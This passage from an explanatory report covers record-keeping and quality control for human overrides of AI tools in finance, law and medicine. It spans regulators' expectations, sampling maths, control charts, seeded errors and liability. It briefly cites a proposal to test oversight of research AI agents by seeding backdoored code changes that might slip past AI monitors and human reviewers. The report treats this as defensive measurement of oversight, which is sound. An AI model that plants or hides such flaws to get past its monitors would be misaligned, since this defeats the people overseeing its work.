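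FINRA's suggestions concern system logs more than decision records, so a firm that follows them may still not know why a broker rejected a recommendation. FINRA also suggests that firms consider how to track the actions and decisions of AI agents, which can complete tasks without a person approving each step. It warns that an agent's reasoning can be hard to trace when a task takes many steps, so a list of the agent's actions may not explain them.

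Separate SEC rules require brokers to preserve certain records, including business communications, which they must keep for at least three years. If a broker stores these records electronically, the system must either prevent anyone from rewriting or erasing them, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. A prompt may count as one of these records, depending on its content and use. An AI-drafted email that a broker sends to a client is clearly a communication, regardless of how the firm classifies the prompt used to draft it.

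### What the UK's financial regulator expects

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. In January 2026 it launched a review of AI in retail financial services, described in A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, and two important sets of rules remain unchanged after it. The Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business, and the FCA can discipline an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

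Firms had complained that they could not tell how these rules apply to AI, and a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of good practice and areas for improvement based on its supervision of firms, industry contacts and testing programmes. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, identifies three main subjects: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to compare each use of AI with the FCA's examples and be ready to show how they meet its expectations.

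The FCA also warned about overreliance on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). This differs from automation bias, because a firm whose only AI supplier fails may be unable to serve its customers even if its staff checked every output carefully. A register of systems and suppliers would help with that problem, but an override log would not.

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the October page does little to clarify what the regulator expects. Examples are easier to apply to similar cases than to new ones. An adviser can learn from another firm's poor practice and still not know how many AI-drafted recommendations to check each month or what to record about them.

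The complaint matters more if the FCA is strict. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. Any enforcement would have to rest on existing duties, because examples of good practice do not create new ones. The FCA could still interpret those duties more strictly than firms did.

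On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents. The FCA wants firms to communicate transparently with consumers, according to O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*. A log of the agent's actions could not show that a firm had done this, so the firm would also need a dated copy of what it told the customer.

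Lawyers have tried to work out which records the older duties imply. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* suggests that firms should be able to show who owns each AI-enabled process, who approved it before launch, what controls apply, and how the firm monitors and escalates problems. For tools that affect customers, it recommends recording how the firm considered customer outcomes and dealt with poor ones. These are sensible inferences, but the records concern the system as a whole, so a firm could keep all of them and still be unable to explain why an adviser rejected a particular recommendation.

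The FCA's older rules on suitability are more useful for individual advice. An adviser who makes a personal recommendation must be able to show that it suits the client. If the AI tool recommended a cautious fund and the adviser chose a riskier one, the client's file should already contain the reasons. For pension transfers, the FCA has required firms to keep suitability records indefinitely, compared with six months under the AI Act.

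### Which record would meet each rule

A detailed override log would supply many of the records in this table, but not the ones about systems, staff training or notices to clients. "Inferred" means the duty is binding but does not specify the AI record.

| Rule or guidance | Force | Record that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| RICS standard, individual outputs | Binding since 9 March 2026 | Written reliability decision by a named surveyor, or dip-sample results for high-volume use |
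| RICS standard, firms | Binding since 9 March 2026 | Register of systems, risk register reviewed quarterly, supplier checks, written notice to clients |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Binding on banks that use their own rating models | Override log with the person responsible, and the later performance of the loans |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Binding on providers of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Automatic system log, kept for at least six months |
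| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates | Design documents and instructions that show how a person can override or stop the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding on deployers of high-risk systems from the same dates | Names and training of the people responsible for oversight, monitoring notes, and system logs for at least six months |
| EU and UK data protection law | Binding for significant decisions about people | Evidence of what the reviewer considered and of their authority to change the decision |
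| ICO guidance on human review | Recommended | Override log with reasons, preferably covering acceptances too |
| ISA 230 | Binding on auditors | Audit file with significant judgements, the people who did and reviewed the work, and dates |
| FRC guidance on AI | Recommended | Description of the AI tool and how the auditor used it |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory | Results of tests on the tool, and a note of what the lawyer verified |
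| *Ayinde v Haringey* | Binding duty to check, record inferred | List of sources checked, with the checker's name and the date |
| General Medical Council duties | Binding duty to keep notes, AI content inferred | Clinical reason for following or rejecting the tool, in the patient's notes |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Suggested | Prompt and output logs, model versions, results of human checks |
| FCA pages of October and November 2026 | Examples and expectations under existing rules | Comparison of the firm's AI uses with the examples, and copies of what it told customers |
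| UK Senior Managers Regime and Consumer Duty | Inferred | Named owner, approvals, monitoring of customer outcomes, and action on problems |
| FCA suitability rules | Binding duty to keep records, AI content inferred | Client file that explains why the advice suited the client, including any departure from the tool |

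## Using the logs for quality control inside a firm

A firm that keeps an override log for its regulator has most of the data it needs to improve its own work, but somebody has to read the log and act on it. Many organisations stop checking an AI tool once it is in use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which only 58.1% monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024.

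### The review cycle

The table shows how the law firm with 500 matters a year might run a review cycle.

| Step | Who does it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Collect: complete the entries and fill any blanks | Lawyers, with an office manager who chases missing entries | Every matter, with a weekly check for blanks |
| Sample: draw five acceptances and five overrides at random | Someone who doesn't advise on the matters | Monthly |
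| Judge: decide whether each sampled decision was right | Two lawyers who did not handle the matter, working separately | Monthly |
| Find the cause: group the errors by task, person and date | The partner responsible for the tool | Quarterly, or at once after a serious error |
| Change something: the tool, the instructions, the training or the review rule | The same partner, who needs the authority to restrict the tool | Quarterly |
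| Check whether the change worked | The two reviewing lawyers, using new matters | The following quarter |

Some quality control steps need a longer interval because some causes of failure show up only across many cases. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 AI tools in its radiology department. Software emails technical staff about failures every day, analysts look at usage and failures every week, and each tool has an annual review. One tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, failed often. Staff reported the failures one at a time, and each looked unique. They learned only at the annual review that most came from a new type of scanner.

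The judging step works best with written criteria. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), a pharmacist and a research assistant separately assessed overrides against criteria fixed in advance, and a physician settled disagreements. The two assessors agreed 94% of the time. Their kappa of 0.87 was far above the 0.47 and 0.28 in the Seoul study of prescribing alerts. The criteria probably helped, though the two studies also addressed different questions.

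Reviewers also need to look for the specific fact that would make the advice wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. Similarly, a lawyer who rereads a letter for general soundness could miss that a claim is late, which comparing its filing date with the legal deadline would reveal.

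### How many items to check

If 5% of accepted outputs are wrong, each output drawn at random has a 95% chance of being right. The chance that n of them are all right is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. For any error rate p, therefore:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True error rate | Items to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
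| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A sample of 59 is big enough to detect a 5% error rate but too small to measure it well. If a sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, because the chance of finding no errors, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. If the law firm checked 60 acceptances and found nothing wrong, up to 5% of all 440, or about 22 matters, could still be wrong.

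Both formulas assume that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers notice only half of them, the firm needs to check 119 items to have the same chance of detecting a 5% error rate. The formulas also assume a large pool of outputs. A small practice with 100 outputs, five of them wrong, needs to check only 45.

### Checking more where the stakes are high

With random sampling, reviewers spend most of their time on routine matters. Suppose next year the firm again has 440 acceptances, and 90 of them involve large sums or a tool estimate near 50%. The reviewers check 30 of these 90 and 30 of the other 350. They find six errors in the first group (20%) and one in the second (3.3%).

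To estimate its overall error rate, the firm has to weight each group's rate by the group's size, because it checked a much larger share of the risky matters. That gives 18 errors (20% of 90) plus about 12 (3.3% of 350), or about 30 errors in 440 matters, a rate of 6.7%. Adding up the checked matters without weighting would give 7 errors in 60, or 11.7%.

Extra checks on low-confidence outputs are useful, but the firm also needs to check high-confidence ones. Its tool was overconfident when it stated 90%, and checking only doubtful outputs would have missed this, the tool's worst fault. Tools with nearly the same overall accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's,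 which would be a difference of 48 reviews on 500 matters.

Automated checks may eventually cover every file. Lynch (2026), in *When compliance becomes abundant*, imagines a future client asking why a firm did not run a check that would have cost almost nothing. The firm would still need to dip-sample the files that passed, since an automated check can miss errors.

### Moving from full checks to samples

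New AI services often begin with a person checking every output. Garfield.Law, an English firm authorised in 2025 to provide legal services through AI, helps businesses recover small debts. Its co-founder, Philip Young, initially checked all its documents himself, which Law Gazette noted would not be practical if the system became widely used. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young planned to switch to "a risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in the results.

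Utah has set out a similar progression for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician first approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second phase, physicians review renewals soon after issue, and in the third they review a random sample. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that the first phase covers 250 patients and the second 1,000, and that physicians review every decision in both. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead gives a 10% sample for the second phase. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250 patients with one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If they also find none in a full review of the next 1,000, that limit could fall to 0.24%,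 but finding none in a 10% sample would lower it only to about 0.86%.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The published results also give an agreement rate of 97%, which counts renewals that either the first or a second physician thought appropriate. The second physician saw only cases where the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A firm that wants a fair second opinion should also send the second reviewer some cases where the first agreed with the AI. The first reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review.

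### What the pattern of overrides suggests

Overrides often cluster. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of the roughly 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert they studied in the Mayo Clinic's hospitals accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The law firm can look for clusters by sorting its 60 overrides by task, person and date.

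A cluster of overrides in one type of task suggests a weakness in the tool. If the lawyers overrode 20 of 50 recommendations on holiday pay but only 40 of the other 450, the tool's information on holiday pay law may be out of date. The reasons in the log could confirm this, for example if the lawyers cited the same recent judgment for most of the 20. But the team that handles holiday pay might just distrust the tool, so the firm should first check whether the panel judged those overrides right.

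An unusual rate for one person may point to a training problem or to inattention, but when the numbers are small it may also be chance. Suppose 20 lawyers handle 25 matters each a year. Even if every lawyer had the same 12% chance of overriding each recommendation, there would be a 4% chance that a given lawyer overrode none, so the firm should expect about one such lawyer each year. It is better to review a larger sample of that lawyer's acceptances than to reprimand the lawyer. Sometimes the person has misunderstood the screen. At the Mayo Clinic, an unexpected jump in the number of results that radiologists accepted, rejected or sent for correction came largely from one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney stone tool but was also clicking on those of another tool. Cook and colleagues explained the mistake and improved the training materials.

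If the rate changes on a particular date, a model update is a likely cause. A firm can test this by running the old and new versions on the same questions with known answers. The law firm Linklaters, in *AI governance and quality assurance* (2025), describes a system that does this for new or updated models, using another language model to check whether their outputs match answers that people have prepared.

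The date may also match a change outside the software. In April 2023, overrides of a Mayo Clinic alert about infection precautions rose sharply, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. Interviews with clinical staff showed that the rise began around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. Nurses at that site, many of them new, also thought monitoring infection precautions was not their job. The equivalent for the law firm might be a new appeal judgment that suddenly makes the tool's advice outdated.

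### A control chart of weekly override rates

Override rates vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. A control chart helps to separate this ordinary variation from a real shift. It plots each week's rate around a centre line at the usual rate, with limits above and below:

limits = p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

Here p̄ is the usual override rate and n is the number of outputs that week. For a larger firm with 200 outputs a week and a usual rate of 12%, the limits are 5.1% and 18.9%. If its lawyers override 44 outputs (22%) in the week after a model update, the firm should investigate. It should also investigate if they override only 6 (3%), since they may have stopped reading the outputs.

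The law firm with 500 matters a year handles about ten a week, so a weekly chart has an upper limit of 43% and no usable lower limit. A monthly chart would be better, but its upper limit is still 27%. A small firm will usually learn more from reading its overrides than from charting them.

The usual rate should come from an earlier, stable period. Cook and colleagues, for example, calculate their limits for usage from data before the current calendar year. If a firm recalculated the limits every week from recent data, a slow decline in overrides would lower the limits too and could go unnoticed.

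A standard chart can also miss a small but lasting change. If the larger firm's rate rose from 12% to 16%, most weeks would still fall inside the limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the weekly differences from the expected number. About eight extra overrides a week would add up to about 48 after six weeks, a total that would be very unlikely to occur by chance. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites studies that used CUSUM methods to monitor medical AI.

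### Finding faults by reading the reasons

The best evidence that override reasons can expose faulty software comes from a US hospital group, Partners HealthCare. A student there noticed that some doctors' comments on overridden alerts were unusually angry. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments. They read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with patients' records and the rule's logic.

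Aaron and colleagues classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that at least one alert had appeared when it should not have under the rule's own logic. Another 13 worked as written but did not take into account important information in the patient's record. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of the rules that had triggered an alert during the study. That is a minimum, because the researchers did not investigate rules with few comments. But one wrong alert was enough to class a rule as broken, so many of the 62 may have worked most of the time.

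The comments often indicated the cause. One alert warned of low potassium in patients whose potassium was normal. It appeared whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, the alert's weekly appearances fell from 977 to 474. Another alert recommended beta blockers for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the software had filed it under a different class. A third called for blood tests for patients who used cyclosporine only as eye drops. The hospital fixed that rule too, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly.

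Aaron and colleagues also tested ways to decide which rules to investigate first. A random pick of 20 of the 120 rules would have included about 12 faulty ones. Of the 20 rules with the highest share of commented alerts, only 8 were faulty. Of the 20 whose comments most often contained words or punctuation suggesting annoyance, 16 were faulty, and a trained text classifier's top 20 included 17. The hospital decided the classifier was not worth the extra work. It now emails all the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts and highlights those that suggest annoyance.

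A partner at the law firm could read all 60 override reasons in one sitting. This would reveal faults that annoy lawyers, but finding the errors they accept without noticing requires a dip sample of the accepted outputs. The method also depends on people writing useful reasons, which few staff in the two Saudi hospitals did.

### Retiring and redesigning alerts

An override resolves one case but doesn't correct the underlying fault, which can affect later cases. In the 2018 study of "inaccurate warning" overrides, doctors were right to override most of the allergy alerts, but staff corrected only one of the underlying allergy entries while the patients were in intensive care. The remaining entries could keep triggering false alarms.

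*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Volunteers, many of them clinicians, each took an alert through ten steps. They reviewed its logic, override data and history, read users' comments, checked the medical evidence, and discussed possible changes with the people affected. They then changed the alert in a test system, released it and monitored the result. To help volunteers choose alerts, the organisers gave each group of alerts a burden score, equal to the number of times the alerts appeared plus ten times the number of interrupting alerts that users overrode.

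After two three-month rounds, the volunteers had reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts, and the weekly total had fallen by more than 70,000, or about 15%. Fewer alerts aren't always better, since a hospital could reduce the total just as much by switching off useful ones. Reviewing the evidence first makes this less likely, but the 15% drop doesn't measure patients' health.

Sometimes the best solution is to send a warning to someone else. The Mayo Clinic's infection alert was originally meant for infection control staff, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended returning it to infection control staff as a silent alert.

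### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong output that a firm inserts to test whether reviewers notice it. The firm knows the right answer, so it doesn't need a panel to decide whether the reviewer missed something.

Airport security has long used the method. *Covert Testing*, a page from the US Transportation Security Administration, describes software that randomly adds images of bombs to X-rays of real bags. The agency scores officers on the images they detect and adjusts their training. GAO, the US government's audit office, withheld screeners' results from a 2016 report because of concerns about the data's sensitivity or reliability.

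*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for companies whose AI agents do research. It would count the seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. If the law firm uses software to check citations before a lawyer reads the draft, it could likewise test the software and the lawyer together by inserting a false citation before the software check, or test only the lawyer by inserting it afterwards.

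The main risk is that a seeded error reaches a client. A firm can reduce it with these safeguards:

- Use copies of closed matters where possible. In a live matter, the software should block all letters and filings until someone has removed the error.
- Have a person who doesn't review the outputs keep a list of every seeded error.
- Tell the lawyer about the error as soon as they record a decision.
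- Check the list at the end of each day and confirm that every error is gone.
- Mark the errors in the log, so that they don't affect override rates or calibration scores.

Lawyers should know that the firm uses seeded errors, but not when. They may review an obvious copy of an old file less carefully than a current one, so tests based on closed matters could understate how well they review.

Suppose the firm seeds 30 wrong recommendations and the lawyers catch 12, or 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, their 42 right overrides imply that the tool made about 105 errors, of which the lawyers missed 63. The panel estimated 44 missed errors, with a range from 21 to 89, so the two methods roughly agree. But the calculation works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high.

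Known-wrong outputs can also help a firm choose how a tool presents its answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a language model. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, physicians followed the model's first choice 80% of the time when it listed possible diagnoses and about 31% of the time when it gave its standard answer. If lawyers miss too many seeded errors, changing the format of the tool's output could help more than telling them to pay closer attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases in training as well.

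### Acting on calibration results

Clients won 72% of the matters in which the tool gave a 90% chance of winning, so lawyers should treat a stated 90% as about 72% until they have data from more cases. This correction can change the advice. Suppose an employer can settle a claim for £15,000, while contesting it would cost £10,000 in fees, plus £30,000 if the employer loses. At a 90% chance of winning, contesting has an expected cost of £13,000, so it is cheaper than settling. At 72%, the expected cost is £18,400, and the employer should settle if money is all that matters. Contesting is cheaper only if the chance of winning is just over 83% or higher, which is slightly above the top of the confidence interval for the true win rate (82.5%).

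The firm has less reason to adjust a stated 70%, since the results at that level are consistent with good calibration. After the correction, however, a stated 90% means almost the same as a stated 70%, so a lawyer shouldn't treat a 90% matter as clearly safer than a 70% one.

With very few cases, the observed rate is too unstable to use directly. If clients had won three of five matters the tool had rated at 90%, relabelling that level as 60% would be rash. One compromise is to treat the tool's stated figure as ten earlier matters with nine wins. Adding the three wins in five gives 12 out of 15, or 80%. The firm chooses the number ten based on how far it trusts the tool at the start, and the choice matters less as real cases accumulate.

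The log should keep the tool's original figure and the corrected one in separate columns. If it kept only the corrected figure, nobody could later tell whether the tool or the correction had become inaccurate. The firm also has to test the correction on new matters, because a correction calculated from 200 matters will look accurate on those 200. A new model version may need a different correction or none.

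Calibration results can also change which outputs need a second review. Suppose the firm requires one whenever a prediction has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the tool gives a client a 90% chance of winning, the implied chance of error is 10%, so the matter would be exempt. But clients lost 28% of the matters with that rating, so the rule should now include them.

If a tool fails on only one kind of work, the firm can withdraw it from that work and keep using it for the rest. Cook and colleagues traced the failures of the artery tool to very large images and very thin slices. Specialists took a median of 19 minutes per case with the tool and 44 without it, but the tool often ran for more than an hour on the large images before failing. The clinic stopped sending it those images while it developed a new model. It also retired a prostate tool after finding that a suitable alternative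 was already in use.

A firm can restrict a popular tool more easily if it has agreed the conditions beforehand. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, a plan for returning to the previous version, and retraining only after someone has found the cause. The law firm might set its warning threshold at two missed errors in a monthly sample of five acceptances, and stop using the tool for a task after any error that would have made a client lose a valid claim. At the current error rate of 10%, chance alone would trigger about one warning a year, so a warning should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban.

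### Records that serve both the regulator and the firm

| Record | Use for a regulator | Use in the review cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Named, dated entry with a reason | Identifies who decided and why | Lets the firm sort errors by person, task and date |
| Dip-sample results | Show that the firm checked its outputs, as RICS requires for high-volume use | Provide an estimate of missed errors |
| Model version | Identifies the matters a fault may have affected | Separates the effect of an update from other changes |
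| Record of changes to the tool or review rules | Shows that the firm responded to a known problem | Gives the date from which to compare results |

A firm and its regulator can use the same data for different aims. Doctronic has to send Utah a monthly report on its renewals and the physicians' decisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* explains that the company also analyses disagreements between its AI and the physicians by level of medical risk. The state wants to know whether the AI approves renewals that it should not. Doctronic also has an interest in finding renewals that the AI referred to physicians but could have approved. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals "overly cautious", and the company can adjust the system to approve more. But the state's office wrote that "for a new system like this, overcaution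 is appropriate and welcome," as quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes combining the two purposes. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their systems, and the paper proposes that this monitoring include both physicians' overrides and the calibration of the AI's confidence. A provider that adopted this plan would need data from the hospitals using its system, so the contract should state who collects what.

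In other respects the two purposes need different data. A regulator investigating a complaint needs the complete entry for one matter, including names, exactly as the lawyer wrote it. The review cycle needs comparable data on many matters, often without clients' names. It also depends on first views, later outcomes and seeded errors, which few rules require. A sample weighted towards risky matters finds faults efficiently, but a firm that reports the sample's raw error rate to a regulator will make its work look worse than it is. An investigator who finds a seeded error without its label could mistake it for real advice.

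## How keeping logs can distort decisions and create liability

Keeping a log can change the decisions it records. Suppose the law firm requires a written reason each time a lawyer overrides the tool, which takes five minutes, while accepting its recommendation takes one click. A busy lawyer who is only mildly inclined to disagree then has a reason to accept that has nothing to do with the client. If a lawyer does override the tool and the case turns out badly, the client's new lawyers can also use the entry as evidence that the lawyer rejected the tool's recommendation.

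### When overriding takes more effort

In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert against prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a common antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to an alert that almost completely blocked the order or to the usual practice. Clinicians who met the block gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the other group.

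The block also stopped orders that patients needed. Four patients got one of the two drugs late, by up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's review board ended the trial after six months, though none of the four came to harm, according to Penn Medicine.

The trial shows that making an override harder can prevent good overrides as well as bad ones. Asking for a written reason is a much weaker obstacle than the trial's near-total block, so its effect is probably smaller. The trial is also not an argument against warnings in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all of them reported better prescribing, and it treats this trial as an exception.

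### Does having to explain make people more careful?

Requiring reasons could also help if people who expect to explain themselves check more. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which students monitored a simulated flight with a computer aid that gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six. In a later study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, followed fewer wrong instructions and missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report.

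The effect of accountability on professionals is less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling airline pilots they were accountable made no significant difference in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did make fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more. In a separate experiment on choosing job applicants, learning that the system made errors led people to check its output more thoroughly, but learning that they were responsible for the decision did not.

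There is little evidence from work with newer AI. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent, and half of them expected to justify their strategy. That half took more time and shared more with the agent. The extra time could mean more careful thought, but sharing more with an AI partner doesn't show that people are better at catching its mistakes.

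Working conditions can cancel out any benefit of keeping logs. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that scarce time and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. It adds that explanations from an AI system help mainly when engaging with them is easier than doing the task unaided. Adding a box for reasons to the log will probably not make a lawyer with ten minutes per matter more careful.

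### Answering for the process or for the result

A firm can hold a lawyer accountable for the process, by asking how they reached their advice, or for the result, by asking whether the client won. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, asks which kind of accountability produces better judgement and whether that depends on the task. A review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to explain their process to someone whose opinion they don't know. People tend to conform to that opinion if they know it, and to defend their decision if they learn only afterwards that they must explain it.

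A junior lawyer who has to explain overrides to the partner who bought the tool may learn to override it less often. The lawyer should therefore explain them to a reviewer with no known preference for or against the tool.

Judging lawyers by results alone would create a different bias, toward settling. A matter that settles never produces a loss in the calibration log, so a lawyer who fears losses can avoid them by settling everything. Results are also a poor measure of whether a single decision was good. If the retailer's true chance of winning was 60%, the advice to contest was sound, even though the retailer would lose four times in ten. It is reasonable to judge single decisions by how they were made and large groups of decisions by their results.

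### Making the effort equal

The firm can reduce the bias towards acceptance by asking for reasons for acceptances as well as overrides. The table compares four rules, on the assumption that each reason takes five minutes and the lawyers' decisions stay at 440 acceptances and 60 overrides.

| When the lawyer must write a reason | Reasons a year | Hours a year | Average minutes per acceptance | Minutes per override |
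|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only | 60 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Overrides and a random fifth of acceptances | 148 | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Every decision | 500 | 42 | 5 | 5 |
| Every matter where the lawyer's first view differed from the tool's | 120 | 10 | 5 in these matters | 5 in these matters |

Asking for a reason every time, for acceptances as well as overrides, removes the bias toward accepting but will probably produce careless text, like the strings of Cs that staff typed in the Saudi hospitals. Asking for reasons for only a random fifth of acceptances takes much less effort, but accepting is still easier on average than overriding.

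The last rule looks best for this firm. Effort matters most when the lawyer initially disagrees with the tool, and in those matters the rule makes the lawyer spend five minutes writing reasons, whether they keep their view or adopt the tool's. However, it requires a first view in every matter, and a lawyer could avoid writing reasons by guessing the tool's answer and entering it as their own first view. It also produces no reasons in the 380 matters where the lawyer and the tool agreed from the start, which included about 29 of the 44 missed errors. Requiring reasons in a small random sample of those matters would help.

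### Token overrides and reasons written afterwards

A manager worried about automation bias might set a target, such as overriding at least 12% of outputs. Such a target is a bad idea even if everyone is honest. If the tool is wrong in only 10 of 500 matters, the firm must make 60 overrides to meet the target, and at least 50 of them will reject correct advice.

If a firm sets a target for how often its staff override the AI, they may make needless changes to protect themselves. A lawyer who is two overrides short in December can change a recommended settlement from £8,000 to £8,200 and log it as an override. This brings the rate closer to the target without improving anything for the client. Firms therefore shouldn't reward or punish staff for their override rate.

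The reasons recorded in a log are easy to make up. A lawyer can fill in a month's missing reasons at once, or paste the AI's output and the final letter into a language model and ask for a justification. The model could write an equally fluent justification for the opposite decision. Even sincere reasons may be wrong if they are written afterwards. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch, and many explained why they had preferred the face in that photograph.

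Clients can sometimes tell when an explanation comes from someone who did not make the decision. Recruiting News Network's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* describes bank officers who had to explain AI decisions to customers. When customers asked follow-up questions, several noticed the officers' confusion, and some moved to another bank.

A useful safeguard is to require the logged reason to include a fact that another person can check. "The tool did not have the minutes of the disciplinary hearing" passes, because a reviewer can compare the minutes with the tool's inputs. "In my professional judgement, the risk was acceptable" fails, because it could be written about any decision. Lawyers can reasonably use AI to tidy the wording if they supply the fact themselves and the log records that they used AI.

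### Michael Power's argument about ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the general case against this kind of record in *The Audit Society* (1997). By then, auditing had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors usually can't inspect the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's own system for controlling it, and organisations respond by producing work that is easy to audit. The audit then reassures everybody whether or not the work is good, and the usual remedy for a scandal is more auditing.

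An override log could also become a ritual. A partner who checks that all 500 entries have a name, a date and a reason can report a 100% completion rate despite the 44 missed errors. Cigna's signed denials were a similar ritual.

The best reply is that some checks can produce unfavorable results that the firm does not control. Two such results did not depend on how well anyone had filled in a form: the panel found missed errors among the acceptances, and the outcomes showed that the tool was overconfident when it stated 90% confidence.

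Power's argument still applies to a firm that weakens those checks. The partner could appoint reviewers who work with the lawyers under review, tell reviewers who decided each matter, or count completed samples without examining the results. Outcomes are harder to manipulate, but most of the firm's matters settle and so have no outcome to check decisions against. If several years of dip samples show no errors, the firm should suspect the sampling before concluding that the lawyers made none.

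### How jurors treat a professional who disagreed with the AI

If the retailer had lost and sued the firm, the log would show that the lawyer rejected the tool's advice to settle. ComplexDiscovery's exercises include the provocative claim that keeping a human in the loop allocates blame before it controls anything. An override entry would be the most obvious basis for that blame.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested the effect on mock jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked people to imagine a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. More than 1,300 people took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each read one version of one case and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who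 sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50% | 64% |
| The AI missed it, and participants learned how often it misses problems | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found the problem | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

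The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share of people who sided against the radiologist by about 15 percentage points compared with using no AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection. Information about the AI's false alarms removed this entire increase in the brain case, but in the lung case the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

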